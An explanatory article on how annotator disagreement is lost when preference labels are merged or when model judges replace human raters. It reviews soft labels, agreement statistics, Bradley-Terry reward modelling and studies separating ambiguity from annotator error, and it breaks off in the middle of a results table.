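# What is lost when model judges replace disagreeing human annotators

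## What is annotator disagreement, and where does a model judge remove it?

Annotator disagreement occurs when people who label the same item give it different labels. These annotators are workers, often hired through a contracting firm, who label or rate data for training or evaluating a model. They may mark a comment as toxic or harmless, or pick the better of two answers to a request made to an AI assistant. Most machine learning projects have kept one label per item, usually the one that most annotators chose. Since about 2023, many projects have also replaced the annotators with a language model, called a model judge, in a practice known as LLM-as-a-judge.

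Some disagreement is plain error, such as a misread instruction or a lapse of attention. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, named the rest human label variation, where annotators do their best and still differ because the item is ambiguous, the matter is subjective or more than one answer is right. Plank accepts a single label for questions like whether a picture contains a bird, but objects to it where people have good grounds to differ. Perspectivism is the position that such differing judgments should be kept and modelled. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, trace disagreement to the data, the task and the annotators, and the three can interact.

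### From five votes to one label

One request from a public dataset reads "Pretend you are a postgresql server." PostgreSQL is a database program that people usually operate by typing commands. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) prints the request with two answers. Answer A is written in the server's voice and describes the server as robust and scalable. Answer B prints the server's command prompt and waits for input. The user may have wanted role-play or a simulated terminal. The request is underspecified, meaning it lacks the information needed to tell which of several reasonable readings the user meant. The request and its two answers form a preference pair.

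The pair comes from HelpSteer2, a dataset for which NVIDIA had three to five annotators rate each item. Suppose, as an invented example, that three of five annotators prefer A and two prefer B. None of the five wrote the request. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the OpenAI paper behind the InstructGPT models, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked annotators to infer what the user wanted and to skip inputs where the task was very unclear. They acknowledged that annotators could guess wrong. A vote for B may therefore reflect a guess about the request as much as an opinion of the answer.

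A majority vote turns the five choices into a single label, "A is better", called the hard label. In training, a reward model learns from many hard labels to score answers, and the developers then adjust the assistant so that its answers earn high scores. In a benchmark, the hard label is the answer key. RewardBench, a common test of reward models, lists a chosen and a rejected answer for each request and counts how often a model scores the chosen one higher.

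Real pipelines often remove more disagreement than a vote count would. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, had annotators compare two answers on a scale from -3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no option for a tie. For each pair, they kept the three most similar votes, averaged them and rounded the result. They dropped the 10% of pairs whose three remaining votes were more than two points apart. They also excluded from training the 22% whose average rounded to zero, such as a pair with votes of -1, -1 and 1. Under this rule, a pair with votes of -1, -1, -1, 2 and 2 would lose its two dissenting votes as outliers and enter training as a unanimous slight preference for the first answer. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, followed much the same procedure for a dataset of more than 40,000 pairs, and took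 large disagreement as a sign that a task was "overly subjective" or that annotators had missed something.

Merging annotators' choices is useful because it cancels out random mistakes. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier OpenAI study, single annotators agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the most common choice of three annotators agreed with them 77% of the time. But the higher agreement is an improvement only if the researchers chose correctly, and the PostgreSQL request may have no right choice until the user says more.

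### Soft labels, entropy and agreement beyond chance

A soft label, the alternative to a hard label, records the share of annotators who chose each option as a probability distribution. Entropy measures how divided that distribution is, in bits. For shares p₁, p₂ and so on, it equals −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …), where an option that nobody chose contributes zero.

| Votes for A and B | Hard label | Soft label | Entropy |
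|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | A | (1, 0) | 0 bits |
| 4 to 1 | A | (0.8, 0.2) | 0.72 bits |
| 3 to 2 | A | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.97 bits |

With two options the maximum is 1 bit, so the 3 to 2 vote is about as divided as five people can be. The hard label is the same in all three rows.

Five votes are a small sample, though. If 60% of all possible annotators favour A, a panel of five will still be unanimous about 9% of the time. Full agreement can also be rare. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five annotators labelled each conversation turn, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of the data.

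Entropy describes disagreement on one item. For a whole dataset, researchers usually report agreement corrected for chance, because two people who label at random will sometimes match. Cohen's kappa is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The correction can be large. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six annotators and a model judge decided whether answers from AI models broke given rules. The judge matched the annotators 86.7% of the time, and kappa was 0.71, which together imply that they would have matched by chance about 54% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance, and is calculated as 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance). *Tiny Moves* (2026) uses it to compare two people and a model judge together, because it extends to more than two raters.

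Annotators tend to show low agreement in preference data before anyone cleans it. Zhang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.268 for MultiPref, another public preference dataset, and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. This measure penalises a clash between strong opposite preferences more than one between slight ones. On the direct comparisons in HelpSteer2-Preference, weighted kappa was 0.489 for the raw votes. It rose to 0.843 after the dataset's team removed outlying votes and pairs with widely spread votes, and to 0.878 after they also removed pairs whose votes averaged zero. The final figure is high because the team deleted much of the disagreement; the annotators' original votes agreed only moderately.

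### What the Bradley-Terry formula makes of dissent

Most reward models learn from preference pairs through the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = logistic(r_A − r_B), where logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a gap of 0.41 gives 0.6, and a gap of 2.2 gives 0.9. Training lowers the loss −log logistic(r_chosen − r_rejected), averaged over all pairs. Given only the hard label "A", the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, whether the vote was 5 to 0 or 3 to 2. If the trainers enter all five votes separately, the loss for a 3-to-2 vote is lowest at a gap of 0.41, which reproduces the split. The formula can therefore represent a divided vote if the votes are kept separate, although in Zhang and colleagues' experiments even training on every vote did little to distinguish divided pairs.

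The formula cannot represent why annotators disagree. It gives each answer one score, the same for everyone, and treats a dissenting vote as chance, more likely when the two scores are close. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists a single scalar reward and the absence of annotator effects among the formula's assumptions, and notes that these assumptions often fail in practice.

Two crowds can each vote 60 to 40 for answer A for different reasons. In one, everybody is nearly indifferent but leans slightly towards A. In the other, 60% firmly want role-play and 40% firmly want a terminal, so answer A is wrong for four people in ten. The formula assigns both crowds the same gap of 0.41, and more pairwise votes would not help tell them apart. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) restates a result that pairwise choices alone cannot identify hidden types of annotator, and that rankings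 of three or more answers are necessary. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reaches a related limit when it divides the gap by a noise level that varies with the request. Doubling both the gap and the noise leaves every probability unchanged, so a near-even split may mean that the two answers are similar or that choices on that request are erratic.

### One model judge in place of five annotators

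When a model judge compares the PostgreSQL pair, it returns "A". There are no votes to merge and no soft label to compute, and the record looks the same as it would after a unanimous human vote.

Model judges replace human annotators in both training and evaluation. Wang, Zeng and colleagues name two widely used preference datasets, UltraFeedback and Nectar, whose makers used GPT-4 as the annotator. They also note that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists in 2025, so the replacement is partial. In evaluation, researchers usually compare a judge with human raters and rely on the judge alone once agreement passes a chosen threshold, according to *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026). The paper objects that a single agreement figure can hide wide variation, citing a study of empathic communication in which weighted kappa between experts and models ran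 from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 dimensions.

An agreement threshold also fails to detect the loss of dissent. Where annotators split 60 to 40, two of them picked at random agree 52% of the time. A judge that always gives the majority label agrees with a random annotator 60% of the time. The judge scores higher than a human annotator because it never gives the minority label.

Model judges do change their verdicts, but often for reasons unrelated to the request. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) gave three judges the same preference pairs with the answers in both orders. The judges reversed their preference on 24% to 45% of the items, depending on the model.

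### Three losses that are easy to confuse

Merging human labels discards the individual votes, but they can be recovered if somebody kept them. HelpSteer2 first appeared with averaged scores only, and its makers later released the individual ones. Merging also hides who voted. In MultiPref, two crowdworkers and two screened experts rated each of about 10,000 pairs. Jha studied the dataset and found that the two experts gave different labels half the time. Even on pairs where the crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the experts, the two groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. The merged label therefore depends partly on who was hired to annotate.

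When only one judge labels an item, nobody collects a second opinion, and this happened long before models took over the work. Ouyang and colleagues' annotators agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, but to save money, only one contractor labeled most of the comparisons, so the data for those comparisons shows no disagreement. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) write in *Position* that the major public preference datasets either have a single annotator per item or merge several annotators' labels into one. Replacing a single annotator with a single model judge therefore loses no recorded disagreement.

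Replacing people with models is a separate change, and adding more judges does not undo it. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on items that 100 people had labelled. The main task was to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli counted a model as wrong when it disagreed with the human majority, and measured how strongly the models' errors were correlated. For k judges with an average correlation φ between their errors, the number of effectively independent votes is k / (1 + (k − 1)φ). With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel has 2.18 effective votes.

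The same calculation on ten human labels per item gave between 4.0 and 5.8 across three datasets. The comparison is rough because Kohli drew the labels at random and treated the annotators as interchangeable. The method also counts a model as mistaken when it sides with a reasonable minority. Still, all nine models missed the majority label on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent judges would be expected to do so on fewer than one. A 9 to 0 vote among models is much weaker evidence that an item is clear-cut than the same vote among people.

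For the PostgreSQL request, it may have been more useful to ask the user whether they wanted a character or a working terminal than to give either answer. A 3 to 2 vote might have been a sign that the assistant should ask, but the label "A" doesn't show the split. Annotators also disagree because of taste or carelessness, though, and asking the user would help little in those cases. It is still unclear whether the discarded disagreement carries information about the request, and whether an assistant could use it to decide when to ask.

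## How much disagreement comes from ambiguous requests rather than mistakes?

Zhang and colleagues studied preference data and traced about a fifth of the cases where annotators preferred opposite answers to underspecified requests. Differences in taste over the style of the answers were a more common cause. Annotators' mistakes are harder to count, because a careless vote and a considered one look the same in the data. The best evidence on mistakes comes from studies of simpler labelling tasks, where researchers reworded the item and asked the same people again, or had annotators review their own labels weeks later.

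### What divided annotators in two preference datasets

Zhang and colleagues used MultiPref and HelpSteer2, whose requests come mostly from real users. MultiPref's 189 annotators compared two answers to each request directly, and could call a tie or mark one answer as slightly or significantly better. For HelpSteer2, about 1,000 annotators scored each answer separately from 1 to 5 for helpfulness. The researchers converted these scores into preferences, treating a one-point gap as a slight preference and a larger gap as a significant one. They used the individual ratings for about 12,000 pairs, including the high-disagreement pairs left out of the original public release.

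A pair counted as diverging if annotators disagreed about which answer was better and at least one of them had a significant preference. By this definition, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. But pairs with significant preferences on both sides were less common in MultiPref (11%) than in HelpSteer2 (15%). The datasets may differ partly because of how preferences were collected, since HelpSteer2's annotators never chose between the two answers directly.

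The researchers then read samples of diverging pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories.

| Class | Cause | Example of what annotators differed over | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecification | Playing a database server as a character or as a terminal | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Verbosity | 356 words or 53 on whether to give a gold or silver necklace | 38% | 44% |
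| Style | Format | A numbered list or headings to compare two kinds of hot pot | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | Two nonsense-verse recipes for refried beans | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Complexity | A more or less technical account of Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | Whether to list ways of physically disciplining a pet | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | Attempting a garbled sum or declining it | 4% | 4% |
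| Refusals | Comply or refuse | Helping with a game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Two kinds of refusal | How to push back on a prejudiced question | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Faulty answers | A wrong algorithm in a mathematical answer | 14% | 24% |

The columns add up to 161% and 162% because a pair can have several causes. For example, annotators may disagree about both an underspecified request and the length of the answers. The four style causes make up about half of all the causes recorded for MultiPref and two thirds of those for HelpSteer2. MultiPref includes requests from a collection meant to provoke harmful answers, which probably explains why its annotators disagreed about refusals so much more often than HelpSteer2's did.

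The "errors" in the last row are errors in the assistant's answers, such as invented facts. Annotators can disagree about a faulty answer because some of them miss the fault or because they differ on how much it matters. Only missing the fault is an annotator's mistake, and the table doesn't separate the two causes. It also has no category for a misread instruction or a hasty click.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotator errors, and that factors such as complexity, verbosity and underspecified requests influence more than 75% of them. Their coding supports the second claim better than the first, because the coders inferred causes from the requests and answers without asking annotators for their reasons. If an annotator clicked at random on a pair with one long and one short answer, the vote would look like a preference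 about length.

The samples were also small. The researchers developed the categories on 100 diverging pairs from each dataset, and three of them then coded 50 new pairs from each to check their agreement. The paper doesn't state which sample its frequencies come from. On the new pairs, Krippendorff's alpha between the coders was 0.68 for MultiPref and 0.62 for HelpSteer2, so the researchers often gave different reasons for the same disagreement.

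### What share of all pairs this implies

Multiplying the two rates gives a rough share of all preference pairs in which an underspecified request contributed to a split:

- MultiPref: 39% × 20% ≈ 8%
- HelpSteer2: 24% × 22% ≈ 5%

The same calculation for faulty answers gives 5% to 6% in both datasets, so underspecification and faulty answers are about equally common causes of disagreement. If the frequencies come from only 50 pairs, sampling error alone means the figure for underspecification could be anywhere from about 4% to 13% in MultiPref and from 3% to 8% in HelpSteer2.

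These figures probably understate how many requests are underspecified, because Zhang and colleagues coded underspecification only when the two answers addressed different valid readings of the request. If both answers to the PostgreSQL request had been written as the server's replies, no annotator could have chosen a terminal's reply, and nothing in the pair would have shown that the request had a second reading.

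Underspecification is also hard to separate from taste. The necklace request is in the table under verbosity, but the user didn't say who the gift was for, and the shorter answer was that the choice depends on the person's preference. Even a pure disagreement about length might disappear if the user had said how much detail they wanted. The 5% to 8% above covers only requests with two distinct readings. Including every request that lacks some useful detail would give a higher figure, but the published frequencies aren't enough to calculate it.

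### Rewording the sentence and asking the same people again

A more direct test is to remove the ambiguity and see whether the disagreement disappears. *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) did this with natural language inference, the sentence-pair task that Kohli mainly used to test model judges. The possible labels are entailment (the second sentence, or hypothesis, follows from the first, or premise), contradiction and neutral. The paper's dataset, AmbiEnt, contains 1,645 pairs, 35.2% of which are ambiguous in a way that changes the label. It includes a rewording of each ambiguous sentence for each reading. Linguistics students wrote most of these rewordings, and the researchers checked them.

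Nine crowdworkers then went through three steps for each ambiguous pair:

1. They chose a single label for the original pair.
2. They saw the ambiguous sentence alone, with three candidate interpretations, and marked which ones were possible. Usually two were real readings and the third was a distractor, which the researchers made by translating the sentence into Yorùbá and back.
3. They labelled the pair again with each candidate in place of the ambiguous sentence.

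One premise was "I'm afraid the cat was hit by a car", and the hypothesis was that the cat was not hit. Seven workers chose neutral and two chose contradiction. All nine chose neutral when the premise was reworded to begin with "I'm worried", and all nine chose contradiction when it began with "I'm sorry to share that". Across all the ambiguous pairs, rewording raised Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement among more than two raters, from 0.12 to 0.67.

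This design separates ambiguity from personal differences because the same nine people label both versions. The group split on the original cat sentence but agreed on the reworded ones, so the wording must have caused most of the original split. If the two dissenters had just been readier than the others to draw conclusions from thin evidence, the group would have split again on the reworded sentences.

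The second step supports this explanation. Workers accepted the real readings 96.7% of the time, and on average 93.7% of them accepted every real reading of a sentence. Someone who voted "neutral" could usually see the other reading too, and picked one because the task allowed only one label. If annotators of preference pairs behave the same way, a vote for the role-playing PostgreSQL answer doesn't necessarily mean that the voter thought the terminal was wrong.

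The experiment has limits. Workers also accepted the distractor 46.7% of the time, so they were fairly lenient, although a distractor could happen to be a fair paraphrase. Comparing the readings just before labelling the reworded pairs may have helped them agree. Because Liu and colleagues chose the pairs for their ambiguity, the rise from 0.12 to 0.67 measures how much disagreement ambiguity causes where it exists, but not how often it exists.

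For requests to an assistant, the effect looks smaller. *Contextualized Evaluations* (2024) added context to underspecified requests, as follow-up questions with answers, before evaluators compared two responses. Agreement between evaluators rose by 3 to 10 percentage points, and in some cases the added context reversed which of two models came out ahead. Percentage points and kappa are different measures, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Still, a modest gain would make sense if people still disagree over length, format and taste once the request is clear.

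### Where the idea came from

The view that a split vote can carry information about a text comes largely from earlier research on language inference. In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) asked whether disagreement in this task was just noise. They had 50 people rate each of 500 sentence pairs from five datasets on a slider from definitely false to definitely true. After they removed unreliable raters and a few pairs, 496 pairs remained, with an average of 39 ratings each.

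Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's test used the shape of the ratings. If everyone is aiming at the same true answer and missing it at random, the ratings form a single hump, which is wider for harder items. If two groups interpret the item differently, the ratings form two humps. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski fitted a one-hump curve and a curve that allowed several humps to most of the ratings, then checked which better predicted ten ratings they had held back. Most pairs had one hump, but for 20% of them, a second hump held more than a fifth of the weight. Where the two curves differed, the one with several humps generally predicted the held-back ratings better, so the second group was not just an accident of who answered.

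Pavlick and Kwiatkowski also gave raters more context, and disagreement went up. The variance of the ratings was 0.34 when people saw single words, 0.41 with full sentences and 0.56 with a whole paragraph. This seems to conflict with AmbiEnt, but AmbiEnt's rewordings settled the exact point on which readers differed, while a paragraph from Wikipedia gave raters more to draw inferences from. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski suggest that people share default interpretations of single words and lose them as the text grows. They also warn that longer texts are more tiring to judge.

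A year later, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, released ChaosNLI, which has 100 labels for each of 4,645 items. They took about two thirds of the items from two standard inference datasets, SNLI and MNLI, picking those where only three of the five original annotators had agreed. The rest come from a related task, choosing the likelier explanation of an event. Even with 100 labels per item, annotators still disagreed substantially on many items.

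*Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (Jiang and de Marneffe, 2022) looks for the causes of disagreement in 450 ChaosNLI items. It defines ten categories in three classes: uncertainty in what the sentences mean, gaps in the guidelines, and annotators' habits. An item could fall into several categories. Based on the paper's counts, about 68% of the category labels assigned concern sentence meaning, 20% the guidelines and 12% annotators' habits.

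That 68% overstates ambiguity in the everyday sense, because nearly half of it consists of cases where the words are clear but readers differ over how likely something is. In one item, somebody calls a thing absurd and Sir James nods. He probably thinks it's absurd too, which some annotators considered enough for entailment while others chose neutral. In another item, the answer depends on whether the hypothesis refers to the time before or after a product's release. Asking the writer which time they meant would settle the second case but not the first, where everyone already understands the sentence. Jiang and de Marneffe point out that both kinds of uncertainty can produce divided labels, so a soft label alone doesn't show which one is present.

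They also found ambiguous items on which people agreed. One premise was that technological advances come in waves, and 82 of 100 annotators read this as including advances in electronics, though it doesn't necessarily. For 18% of the items that depended on the meaning of a particular word, at least 80 annotators chose the same label. High agreement therefore doesn't prove that a text is clear, because most readers may have made the same guess.

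### Carelessness, unclear guidelines and small panels

Annotators sometimes disagree with themselves. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examines cases in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of AI answers, where one person gave identical content different scores. One annotator scored the same neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model at 87 and at 54. Another scored a reply that only repeated the prompt at 47 and at 1, and the higher score suggests that the person hadn't read it carefully. The paper sorts these inconsistencies into absent opinions, preferences made up on the spot, measurement artefacts and genuine preferences that haven't settled yet. It reports only one case (2%) of the last kind. That percentage can't be applied to preference data as a whole, because the paper selected ratings that were inconsistent. Still, the cases show that some disagreements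 between two annotators might also have appeared if one person had rated the same content twice.

Skimming may cause less disagreement than one would expect. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) used mouse tracking to record how annotators read preference pairs. Reading less of an answer was not associated with disagreement in its data. Annotators who re-read tended to agree more, while longer and more circular reading paths were associated with disagreement. One plausible explanation for the longer paths is that annotators went back and forth on pairs that were hard to decide, although the tracking cannot establish this.

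Unclear guidelines also make careful people disagree. Some hypotheses in ChaosNLI are questions, for example, and annotators had no rule for deciding whether a question is true. Better instructions could remove this sort of disagreement without any change to the text. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026), which draws on a literature review and interviews, separates five sources of annotation problems: instructions that leave the answer open, data that lack the necessary information, subjectivity, annotator error and annotators from the wrong population. It calls the first "ambiguity" and the second "impossibility", so an underspecified request counts as impossibility rather than ambiguity. For impossibility, it suggests reprocessing or filtering the data, which suits a dataset but would discard the requests on which an assistant most needs to ask for clarification.

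The labels alone make it hard to tell whether annotators disagreed because a request was ambiguous or because someone made a mistake. Jayaweera and Dorr (2025), in *From Disagreement to Understanding*, argue that ambiguity in the text is the most reliable sign of real differences in interpretation. But they write that no established method separates disagreement caused by ambiguity from disagreement caused by poor guidelines or annotators' behaviour. The balance also varies by task. Xu and Jurgens cite a study of offensive language in which subjectivity was the main source of disagreement, ahead of ambiguity, missing information and sloppy work.

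A small panel's majority can also differ from that of all possible annotators. If 60% of all possible annotators favour one of two labels, a panel of five will choose the other about 32% of the time. When Nie and colleagues collected 100 new labels per item for ChaosNLI, the majority label changed for 25% of the SNLI items and 32% of the MNLI items. These were items with close original votes, so the changes affect only about 4% to 5% of the full development sets.

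Two SNLI items received the same original vote, three annotators for entailment and two for neutral, but showed very different levels of disagreement when 100 new labels were collected for each. For one item, annotators judged whether a person gliding under a huge parachute is "falling to safety", and the new labels split 50 to 50. For the other, they judged whether a woman wearing headphones is listening to music, and 93 of the 100 new labels were neutral. A 7% minority would rarely get three votes out of five by chance, so a change of annotators or instructions may also have played a part.

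Carelessness is a less convincing explanation for the disagreement in ChaosNLI, where annotators of the inference items had to show that they understood the task and were paying attention. They first had to label five easy examples correctly, and about 40% of applicants failed. The researchers then mixed more easy examples into the work and blocked anyone whose accuracy on them fell below 75%.

### Having annotators review their own labels

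*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) introduces a way to separate error from legitimate variation without assuming that the majority is right. Four annotators, three computational linguistics students and one of the researchers, labelled 500 items from the MNLI part of ChaosNLI. They could give an item more than one label and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label, producing 1,933 explanations. At least a month later, the same four people saw all the explanations, including their own, without names and judged whether each one made sense for its label.

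A label counts as an error if every annotator who gave it later rejects their own explanation for it. If any of them still accepts their explanation, the label counts as legitimate variation, even if only one annotator chose it.

| | Before review | After annotators reviewed their own labels | After the other three reviewed them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct labels across 500 items | 878 | 749 | 642 |
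| Labels per item | 1.76 | 1.50 | 1.28 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

Annotators withdrew 129 of the 878 labels (14.7%) as errors, and 37.6% of the items had at least one error. Mistakes were common, and removing them raised agreement. But the remaining 749 labels are too many for one per item, so at least a quarter of the items must have kept two or three. The last column is weaker evidence of error, because keeping only the labels that most colleagues accept raises agreement almost automatically. Earlier annotators had disagreed on all of these items, so these rates don't apply to ordinary data.

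The strict definition also produces some odd results. In one example, newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents according to the premise, and up to $5 according to the hypothesis. One annotator chose contradiction but rejected that label in the second round, although two of the other three annotators thought the explanation for it made sense. The label counts as an error, even though the annotator may have been persuaded by a colleague's explanation for "neutral".

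The data also allow a test of the common practice of treating rare labels as mistakes. Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked the 878 labels by how many of ChaosNLI's 100 crowdworkers had chosen them. Of the 100 least popular labels, 35 were errors, more than twice the rate in the whole set, so rarity is some evidence of error. But at least one annotator stood by each of the other 65. If preference votes behave similarly, dropping outlying votes, as HelpSteer2-Preference did, removes more considered disagreement than error.

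*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzes the same data and finds that the link between ambiguity and error depends on how error is defined. When a label counted as wrong if it departed from the group's consensus, the odds of an error were about nine times higher on ambiguous items. This result is partly circular, because the researchers identified ambiguous items from the annotation patterns themselves. When a label counted as wrong only if the annotator who gave it later rejected it, the odds of an error were about a third lower on ambiguous items. People departed from the consensus more often on ambiguous items, but they were also more likely to stand by their labels.

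Chew and colleagues conclude that stable differences between annotators explain the disagreement in this dataset better than item difficulty does. That conclusion is shaky with only four annotators. In their model of who accepted whose explanations, the items varied almost as much as the people judging them, with standard deviations of 0.97 and 1.08. Much of the difference between people may also have been in how strictly they marked rather than how they read the sentences.

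The share of careless votes in preference data is still unknown. Zhang and colleagues did not ask annotators to explain their choices or review them later, so their figures don't show how many of the votes behind the 39% and 24% were mistakes that the annotators would have withdrawn.

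## How has language research learned from labels that are not merged?

Language researchers have trained models on unmerged labels in two main ways. Some train the model on soft labels, so that it predicts how a group of annotators will divide. Others model each annotator separately to predict which label that person will give. Most of this work concerns classification tasks such as hate speech, irony or emotion, where many datasets record who gave each label. Researchers don't have to separate careless votes from considered ones beforehand, but the model learns from both.

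### Training on vote shares

A classifier produces a probability for each possible label, and training adjusts the classifier to lower a loss. The usual loss is cross-entropy:

loss = −(p₁ ln q₁ + p₂ ln q₂ + …)

Here p₁, p₂, … are the target shares and q₁, q₂, … are the model's probabilities. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. For a 3 to 2 vote for A, the hard-label target is (1, 0) and the soft-label target is (0.6, 0.4).

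| Model's prediction for A and B | Loss with the hard label | Loss with the soft label |
|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.4) | 0.51 nats | 0.67 nats |
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.11 nats | 0.98 nats |
| (0.99, 0.01) | 0.01 nats | 1.85 nats |

With the hard label, the loss keeps falling as the model becomes more certain of A, but with the soft label it is lowest when the prediction matches the vote and almost three times as high when the model is nearly certain of A. That minimum of 0.67 nats (0.97 bits) is the entropy of the vote, so no prediction can have a lower loss.

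Some researchers instead use Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the cross-entropy minus the entropy of the vote. It is 0 when the prediction matches the vote and 0.31 when the prediction is (0.9, 0.1). The entropy of the vote doesn't depend on the model, so both losses change the model in the same way during training. Training on the five votes as separate examples has the same effect, as long as every item has the same number of votes.

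Training on soft labels does little to improve a model's score against the majority label. *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (2026) compares training on hard and soft labels, using texts that can express several emotions. It measures performance with macro-F1, which combines missed labels and false alarms into a score from 0 to 1 and averages it over the emotions. The model trained on hard labels scored 0.616, and the one trained on soft labels weighted by the intensity of the emotion scored 0.607. The soft-label model was much better at matching the annotators' vote shares, but F1 doesn't measure that improvement because every predicted share is converted to a yes or a no before the score is calculated.

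In comparisons of this kind, gains attributed to soft labels can also have another cause. To get soft labels, researchers often have many people relabel an old dataset, and the new majority label may be more accurate than the old label. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) separates the two effects by also training on the new majority labels alone. For two small neural networks, the new majority labels changed accuracy by between 1.3 and 14.8 points, and switching from those to soft labels added 4.0 to 6.0 points. On items where people disagreed, soft labels also brought the models' probabilities closer to the human distribution than the original labels or synthetic labels did.

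A soft label is only an estimate of how people in general would divide. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025), which argues for soft-label training, uses ChaosNLI, with 100 labels per item, and a politeness dataset with an average of 6.7. If 60% of all possible annotators favour a label, the share in a sample of 100 will typically be off by about 5 percentage points, and the share in a sample of six or seven by about 19. A model can average out some of this error by learning from many similar items, but the test labels contain the same kind of error, which limits how well any model can score.

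Methods for learning from label variation have been hard to compare because of how they are tested. Plank observed in 2022 that most papers proposing such methods still scored them against hard labels, and that training directly on unmerged labels had shown more promise for images than for text. In *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation*, Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues (2026) said they ran their empirical study because it was still unclear which methods and metrics perform best. Training on label variation may also have benefits other than accuracy. In *On the Interplay between Human Label Variation and Model Fairness*, Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues (2026) found that it made models fairer than training on majority votes in certain configurations, without any explicit step to remove bias.

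### A separate output for each annotator

A soft label of (0.6, 0.4) doesn't show whether the same people are in the minority on every item. To keep that information, Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, gave each annotator a separate output on a shared model. Their main dataset contains 27,665 posts from the social network Gab. Eighteen annotators marked posts as hate speech or not, with about three labels per post. The method has four steps:

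1. A language model, BERT, turns a post into a list of 768 numbers.
2. Each of the 18 annotators has a small output layer, which uses those numbers to predict that person's label.
3. During training, the loss adds up the errors for the annotators who actually labelled the post. Their corrections also adjust the shared language model, so every annotator's output benefits from posts that the annotator never saw.
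4. For a new post, all 18 outputs give a label. The researchers can take the majority or measure how divided the outputs are.

The argument for this method is that majority labels can be less consistent than individual annotators. If different groups of three annotators label two posts containing the same slur, the majority may label one hateful and the other harmless only because the groups differ. A model trained on the merged labels has to fit both. Each annotator may still have treated the slur the same way every time, and a model trained on the individual labels can learn that pattern.

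On the Gab posts, the majority vote of the 18 outputs, one per annotator, matched the human majority better than a model trained on majority labels did, with an F1 of 59.5 against 57.3 out of 100. Eighteen separate models scored lower than either (53.5) because some annotators had labelled too few posts, and they took about seven times as long to train. One post asked whether "the democrats" were guilty of treason, and a quarter of its annotators considered it hate speech. The majority-label model called it hateful, but only 39% of the 18 outputs did, so their majority vote agreed with most of the annotators.

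The gain was less clear for emotions. On a dataset with 82 annotators, training a model with a separate output for each annotator scored higher than training on majority labels for only two of six emotions. After Davani and colleagues removed annotators with 1,000 or fewer labels, it scored higher on four, but the ranges of scores still largely overlapped.

Separate outputs were more useful for predicting disagreement. On the Gab posts, the spread of the 18 predicted votes correlated with real disagreement better than the majority-label model's confidence did. The predicted votes also differed much more when their majority was wrong. But Davani and colleagues trained a simpler model to predict the amount of disagreement directly, and its predictions correlated with the real disagreement about as well (0.47). Predicting whether people will disagree about a text may therefore not require modeling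 each annotator.

### Annotators as vectors

Separate output layers become impractical when hundreds of people have each labelled a few dozen items. In *You Are What You Annotate*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) represent each annotator with an embedding, a list of numbers that the model learns during training. A second embedding summarises the labels the person gave to other items. The model weights both embeddings according to the sentence and adds them to its representation of the text. The same output layer can then predict different labels for different people, and the method adds less than 1% to the model's size.

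In one example, four people rated the sentiment of a sentence about discrimination against older readers, on a scale from -2 to 2. Their ratings were -1, 0, -2 and -2. A model that saw only the text predicted -1 for all four people. With both embeddings, it predicted -1, 0, -1 and -2.

Deng and colleagues tested the method on five datasets with more than 50 annotators each. The table shows the percentage of individual labels that a BERT model predicted correctly, first for annotators whose other labels were in its training data and then for annotators with no labels in that data.

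| Task | Known annotators, text only | Known annotators, best embedding | New annotators, text only | New annotators, best embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 47.1 | 64.6 | 43.9 | 40.8 |
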